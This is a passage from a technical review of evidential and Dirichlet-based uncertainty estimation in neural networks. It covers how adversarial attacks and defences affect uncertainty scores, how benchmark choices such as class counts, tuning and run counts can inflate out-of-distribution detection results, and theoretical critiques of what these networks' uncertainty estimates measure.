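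EDL's 21.7% at radius 0.5 is therefore worse than guessing, and EnD²'s 15.4% at radius 2 means the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Lower accuracy can't explain these drops, because the test doesn't depend on the predicted class and the share of positives stays the same.

On the motor data, the Posterior Network again seemed to recover. When the attacker altered the OOD readings, the network's AUPR fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at radius 0.5, then rose to 82.6% at radius 2 and 99.4% at radius 4. The rise is probably due to a weakness in the attack rather than the network's robustness. Every alteration allowed at radius 0.5 is also allowed at radius 4, so the best attack at radius 4 must be at least as damaging. PGD must have failed to find these alterations at the larger radii, perhaps because the density there was too flat for the gradient to guide the search. When the attacker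 altered the familiar readings instead, the AUPR was 46.0% at both radius 2 and radius 4, close to chance.

### Randomized smoothing and what it guarantees

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Randomized smoothing can provide something close to a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and combines the answers. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, which limits how much the combined answer can change.

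For an uncertainty score, Kopetzki and colleagues used the median over the copies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an attacker who moves the input by a distance r can shift the median only to somewhere between two percentiles of the original scores. These are the 31st and 69th if r is half of σ, the 16th and 84th if r equals σ, and the 2nd and 98th if r is twice σ. (In practice the network sees a finite number of copies, so the limits hold with high probability, not with certainty.)

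The tester finds a guaranteed lower bound on AUPR for OOD detection by giving every familiar image its highest possible uncertainty and every OOD image its lowest. Swapping these assignments gives a guaranteed upper bound. The table shows EDL's results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN when the attacker alters the CIFAR-10 images.

| Radius | Without smoothing (chance 28%) | With smoothing (chance 50%) | Guaranteed range with smoothing |
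|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.3% | 87.1% | 79.5–92.8% |
| 0.1 | 62.4% | 58.6% | 34.1–95.1% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 60.6% | 31.7–98.7% |
| 1.0 | 17.9% | 62.4% | 30.7–100.0% |

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that smoothing significantly increases robustness. Their comparison makes smoothing look better than it is, because the smoothed test had equal numbers of familiar and OOD images and the unsmoothed test did not. At radius 0.5, smoothing raised EDL from below chance to slightly above it. But at radius 0.1, the unsmoothed network scored 48% of the way from chance to perfect, and the smoothed one only 17%.

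The guarantees are also weak. With groups of equal size, the lowest possible AUPR is 30.7%, so a guarantee of 30.7% is uninformative. Even at radius 0.1, no network had a guaranteed AUPR above 50%, with or without adversarial training.

Smoothing also failed to make attacks detectable. All four smoothed networks had AUPRs of about 50% on CIFAR-10 at every radius. Smoothing raised scores that had been below chance, but it lowered the Posterior Network's score at radius 0.2 from 66.9% to 50.2%.

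### The trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The first version of the study, from October 2020, used smoothing differently. Kopetzki and colleagues set a threshold on the differential entropy to label each noisy copy of an image as familiar or OOD, then took the majority label. They counted the images for which this label was correct and no attack within a given radius could change it.

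The next table shows these shares for noise with σ = 0.5, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data.

| Added to the training data | EDL, familiar | EDL, OOD | Posterior Network, familiar | Posterior Network, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Noisy images | 63.9% | 85.6% | 65.3% | 73.2% |
| Label attacks | 2.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
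| Uncertainty attacks | 1.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A 100% certified share for OOD images doesn't show that a detector works, because a detector that labeled every image OOD would also score 100% and be immune to all attacks. The Posterior Network labeled every image OOD unless it had been trained on noisy images. Strong noise probably made the CIFAR-10 images too different from the clean images used in training.

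Adversarial training sometimes reversed a network's imbalance between familiar and OOD images rather than removing it. With σ = 0.1, the normally trained Prior Network certified 83% of the familiar images and 4% of the OOD ones. After training on uncertainty attacks, it certified 1% of the familiar images and 99% of the OOD ones.

Training on noisy images worked better. For EDL, it raised the average of the two shares from 54% to 75%, compared with 50% for a detector that always gives the same answer. However, 34% of the familiar images were still certified as OOD. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such images worse than adversarial examples because the network is wrong about both the original image and every image near it.

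### Adversarial training

In the 2021 version, adding adversarial training to median smoothing had only a minor effect. For EDL with altered CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, training on label attacks lowered the AUPR for OOD detection from 60.6% to 45.0%, while training on uncertainty attacks raised it to 66.8%. The order reversed at radius 1, with 63.3% after label attacks and 41.5% after uncertainty attacks, so these changes look more like noise than the effect of a defence.

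The study also appears in Charpentier's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024), which gives a more reserved assessment than the paper. The thesis describes the gains from both smoothing and adversarial training as small and the problem as unsolved.

Research on ordinary classifiers is more favourable to adversarial training. *Robust Models Are Less Overconfident* compares 71 pairs of robust and non-robust models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and finds that the non-robust models are overconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* tests publicly available robust models and concludes that defending the predicted class against attack also makes the uncertainty estimate harder to manipulate, without a separate defence.

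Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods using the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods made networks more accurate under attack but worse at using uncertainty to distinguish their errors from correct predictions. The findings are compatible because a network can become less confident overall and still give its mistakes too little uncertainty relative to its correct predictions.

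Sournac and colleagues' method, EV-AT, applies adversarial training to a Dirichlet network. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the input alteration that most changes the logarithms of the α's, and the loss penalizes that change. The researchers prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, the precision changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each class probability by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, for example, the precision can rise by at most about 11% and a probability by at most about 22%. The proof doesn't guarantee that the change stays within ρ on a new input.

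EV-AT was compared with earlier adversarial training methods by AUGRC, on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and AUGRC. However, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which ignores the Dirichlet's precision. The result supports the training method but doesn't show that the extra information in a Dirichlet helps a user reject attacked images.

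### Conflict-aware EDL

*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. Conflict-aware EDL (C-EDL) alters an input in several ways that should not change its class and runs a trained EDL network on each version. If the outputs conflict, C-EDL reduces the evidence, which raises the vacuity.

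The method measures conflict in two ways. The first measure is how much each class's α varies between copies, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean and averaged over the classes. It is 0.008 if two copies give (41, 1, 1) and (39, 1, 1), and 0.63 if they give (41, 1, 1) and (1, 41, 1). The second measure is high when a single copy gives strong evidence for two or more classes.

Transforming the input could help against attacks because an attacker tunes the alteration to an exact arrangement of pixels, which the transformation may disturb. In one example with a network trained on MNIST, a PGD attack on a picture of clothing raised EDL's evidence above the threshold for familiar inputs, but C-EDL's evidence stayed below it.

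Barker and colleagues measured coverage, which should be low for attacked and OOD inputs. C-EDL reduced coverage by up to about 90% for attacked inputs and 55% for OOD inputs, with little loss on familiar ones. The tests included gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, each at several strengths. They also report that C-EDL clearly outperformed other versions of EDL, and that Kopetzki and colleagues' smoothed EDL remained overconfident under attack. Barker and colleagues published the method again in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2026).

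The 90% and 55% figures are best cases, and they don't show how C-EDL would perform against an attacker who knows the transformations. Such an attacker could look for one alteration that raises the evidence on all the copies at once. Detectors have a poor record against attacks designed for them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. C-EDL also needs one forward pass per copy, which reduces EDL's speed advantage over dropout and ensembles.

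### Softmax, dropout and ensembles under attack

The older methods are vulnerable too. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that makes uncertainty estimates unusable while leaving the classifier's accuracy intact, so a user who monitors only accuracy would not notice it. The attack worked against softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on ImageNet classifiers, and against SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain.

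Smoothing can also be applied to other classifiers. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) combines it with rejecting uncertain inputs, which extends the radius within which the guarantee holds by up to 21% on CIFAR-10. This gain is plausible because an attack that only makes the system abstain does less harm than one that produces a confident mistake.

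These results don't show whether Dirichlet networks are more or less robust than the alternatives. The main results of Kopetzki and colleagues include no softmax classifier, dropout or ensemble, and the attacks on those methods used different networks and data. Attacking an ensemble takes more computation because the attacker must compute a gradient for every member, but this is no real obstacle.

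A fair comparison would have to attack each method through the score it uses to reject inputs. If an attacker alters images to fool one network and then tests them on an ensemble of others, the ensemble may appear robust only because the attack did not target it.

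## How a comparison can inflate its scores

Detection tests can mislead even when no attacker is involved. A choice unrelated to how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs can add 30 points to its AUROC. Some of these choices appear in a paper's tables, but others only in its code.

### Unequal class counts

Vacuity is K/α₀, so it depends on the number of classes, K, as well as on the evidence. An image classifier has the same K for every image, but a language model that answers multiple-choice questions may get four options in one dataset and five in another. If a tester scores familiar questions with K = 4 and unfamiliar ones with K = 5, and α₀ stays the same, the vacuity of every unfamiliar question goes up by a factor of 5/4.

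Suppose a network gives four familiar questions vacuities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52, and gives four unfamiliar questions exactly the same values. Vacuity doesn't separate the two groups, so the AUROC is 50%. Multiplying the unfamiliar group's values by 5/4 gives 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. The unfamiliar question now has the higher vacuity in 15 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 94%. The effect is smaller when the scores are more spread out. If both groups start with 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, the same multiplication raises the AUROC only to 62.5%.

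McNamara found this mismatch in the published code for IB-EDL, a variant of EDL that limits how much information the network keeps about its input. The code fine-tunes the language model Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions, and uses other question sets as OOD data. One of these is ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, which the code scored with five classes although 99.5% of the questions in the ARC collection have four options. When McNamara reran the code with standard EDL, vacuity had an AUROC of 85.5% on ARC-Easy. When both datasets were scored with four classes, the AUROC for the same trained model was 54.6%, barely better than guessing.

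In this code, the extra class also changed α₀, because the model's evidence for the letter "E" counted towards it, so the mismatch inflated other scores too. The AUROC for maximum probability fell from 87.1% to 54.7% after the correction. Dividing entropy by its maximum to adjust for the number of classes still left its score inflated by up to 31 points. In a separate implementation, McNamara changed only the K in the numerator, as in the invented example. The AUROC on ARC-Easy was 84.0% with the mismatch and 49.4% without it.

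Extra classes don't change the AUROC if every input gets the same number of them. McNamara proved that adding m classes without evidence to the original K changes a vacuity of u to u(K + m)/(K + mu), which preserves the order of the scores. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of questions, the AUROC stayed at 58.1% when in-distribution and OOD inputs both had five, six, seven or eight classes. When the in-distribution inputs had four classes, it rose to 85.1% with five classes for the OOD inputs and 92.6% with eight.

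The five-class setting seems to come from the code of an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, and at least two later projects copied it. Each project used the setting for every method it compared, so McNamara doesn't think the problem overturns their rankings. The warning is about the absolute scores and comparisons between datasets or papers.

Correcting the mismatch can still change the size of a lead. On ARC-Easy, IB-EDL led EDL by 10.6 points with the mismatch and by 5.0 without it. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, EDL overtook IB-EDL after the correction. That reversal is weak evidence, because the correction also removed some questions, each method had only one training run, and IB-EDL stayed ahead in the separate implementation.

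Comparing the K in the code with the number of answer options in each dataset is one way to check for the problem. Scoring by α₀ instead of vacuity also reveals a mismatch that affects only the numerator of vacuity.

### The regularization weight

Many Dirichlet losses include a penalty, weighted by λ, that pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet. For the losses that Shen and colleagues reduced to one objective, the ideal α for each class is 1 plus the true class probability divided by λ. With ten classes, these values sum to an ideal α₀ of 10 + 1/λ. A familiar image should therefore have a vacuity of about 0.5 when λ = 0.1 (α₀ = 20) and about 0.001 when λ = 0.0001 (α₀ = 10,010), regardless of how much training data there was.

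Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe λ as setting a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty the network may assign to its training examples. A vacuity of 0.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows the value of λ.

A change of scale alone wouldn't affect AUROC, but λ also changes the ranking. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over four OOD datasets. Smaller values gave better detection, and the best was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. There must be a limit, though, because when Khot and colleagues removed EDL's penalty altogether, OOD detection was below chance on two of three jet tests.

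A comparison can therefore favour whichever method had the better λ. This may have happened in the re-test by Shen and colleagues. Their default λ was 0.0001, which did best on the same OOD datasets they used in their main comparison. For I-EDL, they instead used the two weights that its own paper recommends for CIFAR-10, 0.05 and 1. Whichever of these applies to the evidence penalty, it is at least 500 times the default. I-EDL's loss differs from EDL's, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but λ could explain some of the 5 points by which I-EDL trailed EDL on SVHN.

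The best λ also depends on the goal. *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) lists results for EDL on CIFAR-10 at four fixed values of λ.

| λ | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.7% | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 59.7% | 0.131 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 0.086 |
| 10 | 47.3% | 0.137 |

The best λ here is 0.1 for accuracy and 1 for calibration. Using a different uncertainty score doesn't avoid the issue. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* points out that the penalty can change the predicted probabilities as well as the amount of evidence, so it can affect entropy as well as vacuity. The best check is to plot each method's AUROC against λ. If a method leads at only one value, the lead probably comes from the tuning.

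### Tuning on the OOD test sets

The easiest way to find a good λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the OOD test data. This can inflate the reported score because the test data was used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of leak pervasive in OOD research. A common safeguard is to tune on some images from an OOD dataset and test on the others.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, showed that this safeguard is too weak, because a detector can learn to recognize the dataset instead of what makes an input unfamiliar. They fitted detectors to the internal features of ordinary classifiers, using 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100. They fitted one version of each detector with half the images from the OOD dataset it would be tested on, and another with images from the other OOD datasets only. The table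 gives the average AUROCs.

| Fitted to OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 weights | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| One weight per feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

Fitting a weight for every feature seemed to improve detection by 14 points on CIFAR-100, but on a dataset that wasn't used to fit the detector, it made detection 6 points worse than no fitting.

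A linear detector fitted to one OOD dataset works less well on others because each dataset lies in its own direction from the familiar data, and the detector works best along the direction it was fitted to. If the angle between two datasets' directions is θ, a detector fitted to one achieves only cos θ times the best possible separation on the other. For example, if the best detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images by three standard deviations, its AUROC is 98%. A detector fitted to a dataset 60 degrees away achieves half that separation, and its AUROC is 86%. For features that reveal which classes an image resembles, Lee and Kang measured an average cosine of 0.42 between datasets' directions, which corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

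None of these detectors was a Dirichlet network, so the figures are only a rough guide. Since λ is a single number, tuning it on the test data might inflate the AUROC by a point or two, as tuning the single constant in the table did, and that is enough to decide many published comparisons. When Lee and Kang chose that constant on OpenOOD's separate validation dataset, they found no inflation. A Prior Network has much more capacity to learn to recognize a particular dataset, because it fits all its weights to OOD data.

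Using a separate validation dataset still leaves an arbitrary choice of which dataset to use. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that this choice could change the ranking of detectors. Their alternative uses only the training data. They leave out a few classes, train a network on the rest, tune the detector to flag the missing classes, and average over several such splits. For detectors with many parameters, this worked better than tuning on noise or adversarial images, and for those with few, it worked about equally well.

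Lee and Kang were less successful with this approach on CIFAR-100. Their tuned detector did worse than one with nothing to tune, and the chosen constant varied tenfold between splits. Tuning λ this way would also take a lot of computation, because each value requires training a new network for every split.

### OOD training data that resembles the test data

Charpentier and colleagues measured how much a Prior Network gains from seeing the test dataset in training. They trained two reverse-KL Prior Networks on MNIST digits, one with random noise as the OOD data and the other with Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUPRs with Dirichlet precision as the score and ID inputs as positives. "Unscaled" images have pixel values up to 255 instead of 1.

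| OOD training data | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST, unscaled | KMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 72.2% | 53.8% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 78.1% | 87.5% | 9.1% |

Training on pictures of clothes made the network perfect at detecting clothes. It also improved detection of KMNIST's Japanese characters, so some of the benefit was general, but the 100% score on clothes greatly overstates how much. The limit was clearest on unscaled images, where the network usually flagged clothes as unfamiliar but did no better on characters than the network trained on noise.

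The overlap can be less obvious. Malinin and Gales trained their CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as OOD data and tested it on TinyImageNet, among other datasets. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet both contain small photographs of everyday objects, so the network may have trained on some of the kinds of object it later had to detect as unfamiliar. A tester can check this by repeating the training with a different type of OOD data and seeing how far the score falls.

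### Choosing the best score afterwards

A Dirichlet network has more uncertainty scores than a softmax classifier, so it has more chances of a lucky result. Suppose a method has 14 equally good scores whose measured AUROCs each contain an independent random error of one point. On average, the best of the 14 will look 1.7 points better than it is, while the best of two will look 0.6 points better. Scores from the same network tend to rise and fall together, so the advantage from having more scores should be smaller in practice.

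The choice of score also affects the comparison. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the OOD data, Shen and colleagues found that EDL beat the Posterior Network by 9.3 points with mutual information but by only 1.5 with differential entropy. Someone could therefore make EDL look much better than the Posterior Network, or about the same, by choosing which score to report. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Natural Posterior Network's AUROC on SVHN differed by 49 points between the same two scores.

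Mucsányi and colleagues had a good reason to report each method's best result from up to fourteen scores, because a badly chosen score can make a good method look bad. But a user has to choose one score in advance. In their comparison, the Shallow Ensemble, a single network with several output layers, was the best at detecting corrupted ImageNet images among methods that output or sample a distribution. With the standard aleatoric and epistemic estimates instead of its best score, it did no better than softmax.

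In a fair test, researchers choose the score from theory or validation data before anyone sees the test results. If a paper reports only the best score for each method, every method should have been tested with the same number of scores.

### Unequal networks and accuracy

The choice of network can affect detection scores more than the choice of method. Charpentier and colleagues trained the Posterior Network with four different encoders and tested how well each version distinguished CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar SVHN images. With Dirichlet precision as the score, the AUPR was 57.7% for a small convolutional network, 67.1% for AlexNet, 72.3% for ResNet and 77.7% for VGG16. The ResNet version was the most accurate classifier but came second at detection.

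Using the same network for every method removes this problem only if all the methods work well with it. For example, the Prior Network did worse with batch normalization in Shen and colleagues' re-test, so a shared network that uses batch normalization puts it at a disadvantage.

Readers can often spot a weak baseline by its low accuracy. In the VGG16 comparison on CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network classified 84.9% of images correctly, the reverse-KL Prior Network 64.8% and the original Prior Network 27.5%. Malinin and Gales had reported 92.5% for the reverse-KL version. Charpentier and colleagues trained on less data and used noise as the OOD data, which may explain part of the difference.

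They argue that uncertainty estimates should be good whatever the accuracy. This is reasonable to ask of a network in use, but nobody would use a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies nearly three quarters of the images. Outscoring such a classifier shows only that the other network trained properly, not that its method is better. Unequal accuracy also changes which inputs count as positive in tests of error detection.

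### Too few training runs

Two copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights can vary widely in how well they detect OOD inputs. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for two networks, each trained separately ten times on CIFAR-10. The same detector's false-positive rate varied strongly between copies, and which of two detectors did better could depend on the copy. Networks trained on ImageNet varied less, but still too much to ignore.

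Many papers average over five runs, which may not be enough. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments per method to estimate how often each would win a five-run comparison. Three methods usually beat both the softmax baseline and dropout, but chance largely determined which of the three came first. On TinyImageNet, with one version of AUPR as the metric, every method, including the softmax baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning.

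Five runs can be too few to tell which of two methods is better. In the re-test, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, the Posterior Network's AUROC was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and Belief Matching's was 71.5% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The standard error of the difference is √((5.6² + 9.6²)/5), or 5.0 points, which is more than the 4.4-point lead. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 31 runs of each method.

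Papers also differ in what they report after the "±". Shen and colleagues give standard deviations, but Charpentier and colleagues give standard errors of the mean, which are 2.2 times smaller for five runs. A table that mixes the two makes the methods reported with standard errors look more stable than they are.

### A checklist for a comparison

The early steps need only the paper or its code, and the last two require new experiments.

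1. Write down K, the number of inputs and the positive class for both sides of every test. If K differs, ignore the vacuity results until someone has scored both sides with the same K.
2. List all the data that influenced training, λ, the choice of score or the decision to stop training. Discount the result on any OOD test set that appears in the list or closely resembles something in it.
3. Look for a plain softmax classifier with the same architecture. If the new method trained on OOD data, the softmax classifier should have trained on them too.
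4. Compare each baseline's accuracy with the figure in its original paper. A large shortfall suggests a failed training run.
5. Count the settings and scores that each method could choose from, and find out which data decided the choice.
6. Divide the lead by its standard error. Treat anything below about 2 as a tie.
7. Retrain the leading method and its closest rival with several values of λ and new random seeds.
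8. Test both on an OOD dataset that played no part in any earlier choice, and use that result to decide between them.

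## What surveys and critical studies concluded

Both surveys of Dirichlet networks recommend them, one with clear reservations. The critical studies mostly conclude that the networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, don't actually measure it. These estimates can still be useful for detection if they are higher for unfamiliar or misclassified inputs than for others.

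### What the surveys recommend

Ulmer and colleagues found that datasets and evaluation methods varied so much between papers that a fair comparison was difficult, but they still ranked the methods. For image classification, they judged the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network best on the tested benchmarks, in both accuracy and quality of uncertainty estimates. For users who lack the computing power for a density model, they suggested simpler networks with a penalty that keeps the Dirichlet from becoming too sharp.

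This ranking summarizes published results, and those for the two posterior networks came mainly from the group that designed them. Later tests did not confirm the ranking. When Shen and colleagues re-tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network came in the middle and the Natural Posterior Network came last. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the Posterior Network second for error detection on ImageNet, but behind softmax for detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

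The survey's conclusion that ensembles remained state of the art on many uncertainty benchmarks has held up better. Ulmer and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of an ensemble, whose members can solve the same task in different ways. Using a Dirichlet network saves computation but loses this diversity. In the later comparisons under equal conditions, the ensemble was the best method for abstaining on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and it beat every penalized version of EDL at detecting unseen particle jets.

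The survey also lists weaknesses, including the vulnerability to attacks that Kopetzki and colleagues measured. Another is that networks may detect when known features are missing but not when new ones are present, as work by Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer (2022) suggests. Such a network would not flag a picture of a dog with wings as unfamiliar, because the picture has all the features of a dog. Ulmer and colleagues expect posterior networks to fail in these cases because the encoder would have discarded the new features.

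*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, by Junyu Gao and colleagues, focuses on Sensoy and colleagues' EDL and its successors, and covers many more applications than Ulmer and colleagues' survey. It describes EDL as providing reliable uncertainty estimates with little extra computation. The two surveys also use conflicting names. Ulmer and colleagues call Sensoy's method a prior network, while Gao and colleagues count it as a type of posterior network because its output already includes the evidence.

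Gao and colleagues trace vacuity to subjective logic, on which EDL is based. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of a belief b_k in each class and an uncertainty u, the vacuity, which together add up to 1. Each class also has a base rate a_k, its probability before any evidence. The matching Dirichlet has α_k = W·b_k/u + W·a_k, where W is a positive number called the prior weight. Summing α_k over the classes gives α₀ = W/u, so u = W/α₀. The usual formula for vacuity, K/α₀, is the case where W equals the number of classes, K.

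Vacuity therefore depends on the chosen value of W. In the earlier example, with 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes, vacuity is 0.2 when W is 10 but 1/41, or about 0.02, when W is 1. Changing W does not change how inputs rank by vacuity, since more evidence always means lower vacuity. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe vacuity as often synonymous with epistemic uncertainty, an interpretation the critical studies dispute.

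### Why labels cannot determine the spread

Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proposed two requirements in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and the distribution over class probabilities should shrink to a single point with unlimited data.

They argued that the Posterior Network's loss can't meet both requirements. If the penalty weight λ is zero, the ideal distribution is a single point no matter how little data there is, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. If λ is too large, the distribution never shrinks to a point. They also claimed that a positive λ that is too small violates the first requirement.

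Shen and colleagues agree with the overall criticism but found a mistake in the proofs of the last two claims, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. They conclude that, after correction, the claim about a large λ still holds but the claim about a small λ does not. Their own theorem extends the large-λ claim to every positive λ.

A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes it, on average, by reporting the true distribution. Cross-entropy is proper for class probabilities, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2023 that virtually no loss is proper for a distribution over class probabilities.

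Suppose someone draws a coin's chance of heads from the flat Dirichlet (1, 1) and tosses the coin once. The probability of heads is one half, the same as if the chance were drawn from a Dirichlet (100, 100). A loss computed from only one toss per coin therefore can't distinguish the two distributions. Similarly, most training images have only one label.

Shen and colleagues reply that this result is limited because it assumes a loss based on individual labels. A distilled network such as EnD² learns from many lists of class probabilities for each image, and its loss depends on how much those lists vary.

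*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* provides a standard for judging the spread of a Dirichlet network's predicted distribution. Jürgens and colleagues imagine training an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size. The variation in predictions for a given input across these runs is the epistemic uncertainty that the Dirichlet network's spread should match. They conclude from theory and experiments that Dirichlet networks don't represent this uncertainty faithfully.

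Hüllermeier and Waegeman co-wrote all three of these papers and the 2026 study discussed below, so these four critical papers do not come from four independent groups. Shen and colleagues are a separate team.

### A target that ignores the amount of data

The ideal α's in the discussion of λ come from a theorem by Shen and colleagues. It covers the losses of Belief Matching, both posterior networks and the reverse-KL Prior Network (without its OOD term). For an input x, the ideal output is

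Dir(**α₀** + νη(x)).

Here η(x) is the list of true class probabilities for x, ν is 1/λ, and **α₀** is the vector of prior parameters (usually all equal to 1), not the precision.

The proof has three steps:

1. For an image with label y, the loss is equivalent to the KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet and a target Dirichlet that has ν added to the parameter of class y. The logarithm of the target's density at a list π is ν ln π_y plus a constant.
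2. The same kind of image can have different labels, so the network has to fit the average of these logarithms, which is ν Σ η_k(x) ln π_k plus a constant.
3. This average is the logarithm of another Dirichlet density, with νη_k(x) added to each class. Fitting all the separate targets is therefore the same as fitting this single one.

For a general prior p(π) and likelihood p(y|π), the target density is proportional to p(π) exp(ν E[ln p(y|π)]), where E is the average over the labels of x. EDL's squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but that target has no simple formula. The theorem does not cover I-EDL because its likelihood depends on the network's own output.

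The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. If images of a certain kind belong to three classes with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and λ is 0.01, the target is (71, 21, 11). Counting labels and applying Bayes' rule would give about (8, 3, 2) after 10 such images and (7001, 2001, 1001) after 10,000. The mutual information would fall from 0.07 nats to 0.0001, whereas the network's target keeps it at about 0.01. In effect, the target always represents evidence from 100 images, because the user set λ to 0.01.

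The aleatoric estimate depends on λ too. If an image clearly belongs to one of ten classes, its aleatoric uncertainty should be zero, but the expected entropy of the ideal output is 1.49 nats when λ is 0.1 and 0.009 nats when λ is 0.0001.

To test the theory, Shen and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant. They found similar behaviour on toy data.

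Mucsányi and colleagues found that EDL's mutual information fell by 72% when the CIFAR-10 training set grew tenfold. The theorem allows for this fall, although the two results seem to conflict, because it describes the ideal output with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. It doesn't describe how a real network approaches that output. A network trained on few images may recognize fewer of the held-out ones and so give them less evidence. The theorem does show that the uncertainty won't fall to zero, but the claim that it never shrinks with more data is too strong.

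The theorem also implies that, without an OOD term, the loss doesn't determine the output for an unfamiliar input, because it averages over familiar inputs.

### Dirichlet networks as energy-based detectors

If the precision doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, something else must explain why it succeeds at detecting OOD inputs. Shen and colleagues point to an energy-based method that Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and adds two penalties, one for familiar inputs whose energy is above a chosen limit and one for OOD training inputs whose energy is below a second, higher limit.

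A Dirichlet network does almost the same if the energy is defined as −ln Σ α_k. For familiar inputs, its loss pushes the sum of the α's towards roughly ν, so the energy approaches −ln ν. For OOD inputs, a Prior Network's loss pushes the sum towards K, so the energy approaches −ln K. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, these energies are about −9.2 and −2.3. On this reading, the Dirichlet is a convenient way to train a detector, and the numbers it produces have no further statistical meaning.

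The match is closest for Prior Networks. The other methods train without OOD data, so they carry out only the half of the procedure that lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This interpretation also fits Shen and colleagues' finding that switching to a simple squared-error loss hardly changed detection. Training Liu's detector on the same networks would be a more direct test, but Shen and colleagues' main comparison includes only Dirichlet methods.

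### Bootstrap distillation

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single trained network. Their remedy is bootstrap distillation, the method from their re-test, in which a Dirichlet network learns to copy 100 classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the images. For each training image, the Dirichlet network learns to assign a high density to the classifiers' 100 lists of class probabilities. A temperature that falls from 5 to 1 makes early training easier.

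More data should make the 100 classifiers agree more closely on familiar images, so the Dirichlet network's uncertainty should fall. In the sample-size experiment, it fell steadily to almost zero. Shen and colleagues leave a full proof to future work.

Even if the uncertainty falls, it may be the wrong size. Any two of the subsets share many images, so their classifiers are more alike than classifiers trained on fresh data. For a simple average, the standard deviation between 80% subsets is only half that between fresh datasets of the full size. For a classifier, the error in the estimated uncertainty could be larger or smaller, because random starting weights add some variation between networks.

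Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem. The method assumes that the classifiers disagree on them, which isn't guaranteed. Even if they do, the Dirichlet network learns to match their outputs only on training images, so its training doesn't include that disagreement. Like every other Dirichlet network, it has to generalize to new inputs from what it learned in training.

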